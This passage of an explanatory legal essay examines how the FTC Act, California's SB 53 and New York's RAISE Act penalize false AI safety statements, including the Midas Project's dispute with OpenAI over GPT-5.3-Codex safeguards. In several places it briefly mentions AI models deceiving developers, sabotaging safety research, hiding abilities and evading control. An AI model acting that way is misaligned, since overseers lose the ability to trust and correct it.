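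A consent order is therefore the most likely way for an FTC case to end. The company typically admits nothing and agrees not to misrepresent its safety practices, often for twenty years. It can then be penalized for violating the order, though it couldn't be for the first violation. If the company left a false sentence about its monitoring online for 60 days, each day would count as a separate violation. At the statute's base figure of $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $600,000 before adjustment for inflation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The order's other effects would matter more. It could require an independent auditor or records of every test, and a regulator would no longer have to argue about whether the company's safety statements are promises.

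AMG Capital does not limit the states, which sue under their own statutes. A company that settles with the FTC could still owe penalties to California, Florida and the other states, because the FTC's order would not bind them.

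## Statutes that forbid false safety statements directly

The states suing OpenAI rely on laws that apply to almost any business. California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and not make false statements about it. Under the AI laws, the government does not have to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers.

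### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

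A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the developer's oversight. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, the developer must publish the new text and a justification. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

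The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented their framework or comply with it. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

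Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can owe it for a banned statement, a missing document, an unreported serious incident, or a failure to comply with its own framework. The state can therefore enforce the promises in a company's published framework without proving deception.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the statute without owing a penalty under it, though a prosecutor could still challenge the lie as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

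Amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same bans on false statements and the same exception as California's law.

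New York's law differs from California's in some ways. It requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add publication requirements. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the law states that it creates no private right to sue.

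An earlier version, as National Law Review summarized it, prohibited false or misleading statements only if developers made them "knowingly", but it also covered omissions. The amended text makes it easier to sue developers over careless statements but harder to sue them over omissions.

New York's attorney general may also have better evidence than California's. Both states require large developers to send a state office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In New York, the office must consider passing these summaries to the attorney general. California's SB 53 does not require this and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. New York would therefore be more likely to notice if a developer called a risk low on its public page but serious in its confidential summary.

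### Audience and materiality

If the hypothetical chatbot company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, its argument that it wrote the policy for researchers, not subscribers, would fail, because the ban does not mention consumers or sales. A false statement in a technical paper or at a legislative hearing could break the law as easily as one on a sign-up page.

A direct ban on false safety statements makes the state's case easier to prove but is more open to constitutional challenge. A developer could argue that a technical paper is not commercial speech and that the ban must therefore pass a much stricter test. California's best answer would probably be that the ban covers only facts about a developer's own risks and excuses reasonable mistakes.

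SB 53 does not define "materially" either. In deception law, materiality depends on consumers' choices, but the legislature said it meant SB 53 to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. A court would therefore probably ask whether the statement could affect how an official or an informed member of the public judges the danger. A claim about night staffing might well affect that judgment even if no subscriber would cancel over it.

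### Net impression and intent

The word "misleading" in SB 53 suggests that a true statement can violate the statute if it leaves a false impression. The statute does not mention net impression or include rules for reading a document, so courts would probably borrow from deception law. But the relevant readers would include officials and specialists, which could help a company that qualified a claim with "by default" and hurt one that misused a technical term.

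Silence is riskier for a developer under SB 53 than under Section 5. The FTC has refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The developer can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

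The biggest difference is over intent. Section 5 has no general good-faith defense, whereas SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. Suppose the invented company's chief executive, relying on the head of safety, announces that staff watch every test. If he checked the rosters but someone had falsified them to look full, the exception should protect the company unless it is held responsible for what the falsifier knew. If he had left weekly reports of empty night shifts unread in his inbox, he would have acted in good faith but not reasonably.

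The exception applies only to statements. If the company promised in its framework that staff would watch every test, it could still owe a penalty for failing to comply with the framework, even if the chief executive sincerely believed the company had complied.

### Penalties

| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The federal government | Usually none for a first violation |
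| California's false advertising law | The attorney general and local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The California false-advertising figure, a maximum of $2,500 per violation, comes from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. At that rate, 400 violations carry the same maximum penalty as one violation of SB 53, so which law could cost a company more depends on how many people saw the statement. If a court counted one violation per reader, a false sentence read by 100,000 Californians on a sign-up page would carry a maximum of $250 million under the false-advertising law. The same sentence read by only 50 people in a technical appendix would carry a maximum of $125,000, less than the $1 million maximum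 under SB 53.

It is unclear how courts will count violations of SB 53. The FTC Act treats each day of a continuing violation of an order as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such rule. A single penalty of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

### What a disclaimer can still do

The invented company's disclaimer says that its policy creates no enforceable duties, rights or guarantees. If the policy is its frontier AI framework under SB 53, the disclaimer is wrong about duties, because the law requires the company to comply with the framework. The disclaimer might also violate the law's ban on misleading statements, since a reader could conclude that the company is free to ignore the framework.

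The disclaimer is more accurate about customers' rights. Neither state lets customers sue for violations of the framework rules, so a company could accurately write, "This framework gives customers no contractual rights," though it would still have to follow the framework.

Companies can also try to keep their most ambitious promises outside the legally required document. If Anthropic broke a promise in its voluntary scaling policy, it could argue that it had not violated its separate compliance framework under SB 53. California could answer that both documents count as frameworks, because the legal definition covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have a harder time defending the separation, since it has written that its two frameworks together describe its practices.

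Even if the argument succeeded, it would protect a company only against the charge of noncompliance. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, so a false description of current safeguards in a voluntary policy could still violate the ban.

### Whether the statutes displace deception claims

Neither SB 53 nor New York's act displaces existing deception laws. SB 53's duties are "cumulative with any other duties" and do not limit existing rights or remedies, and New York's act has a nearly identical clause. SB 53 does override new city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but city attorneys can still enforce the state's false advertising law.

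A company can therefore comply with SB 53 and still deceive its customers. Suppose the invented company formally amends its framework on March 1 to allow tests that staff don't watch, and publishes the new version on March 28. It has met the 30-day deadline, but its website told subscribers for four weeks that staff were watching. The FTC or a state could challenge that statement as deceptive.

General law also covers far more subjects. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one teenager at a time will almost never meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the claims by Florida and the eight other states about children would not fit. States have turned to general law even for the attack on Hugging Face. In August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).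 The caption of California's November suit cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute rather than SB 53.

General deception statutes may also last longer than AI-specific laws. DWT notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. A ban on deceiving customers in any industry is harder to attack as a burden on AI.

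### The Midas Project's allegation

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

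OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It calls the wording ambiguous and had given this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

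Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

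If the framework did require the safeguards and OpenAI omitted them, as alleged, then OpenAI failed to comply, and its good faith would be no defense. But SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A court might accept the company's own reading if it was reasonable, or adopt the one most readers would give it.

OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If it was wrong about the framework, that sentence could be a false statement about compliance, but the good-faith exception would help. OpenAI could cite the proxy tests and its advisory group's judgment as evidence that its confidence was reasonable. The clarification in the safety report is harder to defend, because if it changed what the framework required, OpenAI should have published it as a modification, with a justification.

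California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no lawsuit over the release seems to have followed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, because the Hugging Face attack had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. An incident must normally be reported only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The ban on false statements has no such condition, so a misleading account of how OpenAI contained those tests could violate SB 53 even though OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

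*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of liability argue that punishing false safety statements will lead companies to say less about safety, and to say it more vaguely, because prosecutors can't test a paragraph about values the way they can test a precise promise.

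Privacy policies are some evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Companies kept publishing privacy and security promises for decades after the FTC began suing over broken ones, partly because customers demanded them and some laws required them. But Wyndham's customers could not easily tell which hotels its security promises covered, and lawyers had good reason to draft them that way.

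Vagueness has other causes too. Gateway Learning was already making money by renting out customers' information when it loosened its privacy policy, and the FTC had not yet sued.

The critics have a stronger example in corporate climate claims. Environmental campaigners call it "greenhushing" when companies keep their climate goals but stop publicizing them. Coca-Cola's recycling targets show why a company might do this, since Earth Island would have had much less basis for suing a rival with no published targets. The appeals court tolerates companies that try seriously and fail, which should reassure those with real plans, but they might have to pay for years of litigation before a court agreed that the plans were real.

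Neither field settles the question, since nobody can count the statements companies decided not to publish. AI policies offer a more recent hint, as Anthropic replaced its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the critics' theory, but Anthropic gave other reasons. Fear of liability better explains the practice of keeping voluntary promises in a separate document.

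One way to prevent silence is to make publication mandatory. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework can still be vague, and because a developer must comply with whatever it writes, a cautious lawyer has a reason to write as little as the law allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. New York may do better, since its law requires detail and its new office can write rules about what that means.

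The good-faith exception protects honest companies under SB 53, which gives them less reason to use vague language to avoid liability. But it does not apply to claims under Section 5 or the Unfair Competition Law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A developer that made a reasonable mistake about its night staffing could escape SB 53's ban and still face an FTC complaint. Lawmakers could extend the exception to all safety claims, but AI companies would then have a defense for their advertising that Kraft did not have when the FTC challenged its cheese ads.

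Companies can also be specific at little legal risk by reporting what they have done. "Between March and May, staff watched 96 of our 104 overnight tests" is more informative than a promise to watch every test, and it stays true if the staffing later changes. SB 53 already encourages this by requiring summaries of test results with each new model. A stricter version of the law could require more results and fewer plans.

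These replies assume that states may compel AI companies to publish. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is challenging a separate California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. According to a commentary by Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, while OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without suing. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July, when Open Markets Institute (2026), an advocacy group, joined a brief defending the law. SB 53 allows a court to strike down one part and keep the rest. If xAI wins on grounds that also cover safety frameworks, the ban on false statements might therefore survive, though developers could then avoid it by saying nothing.
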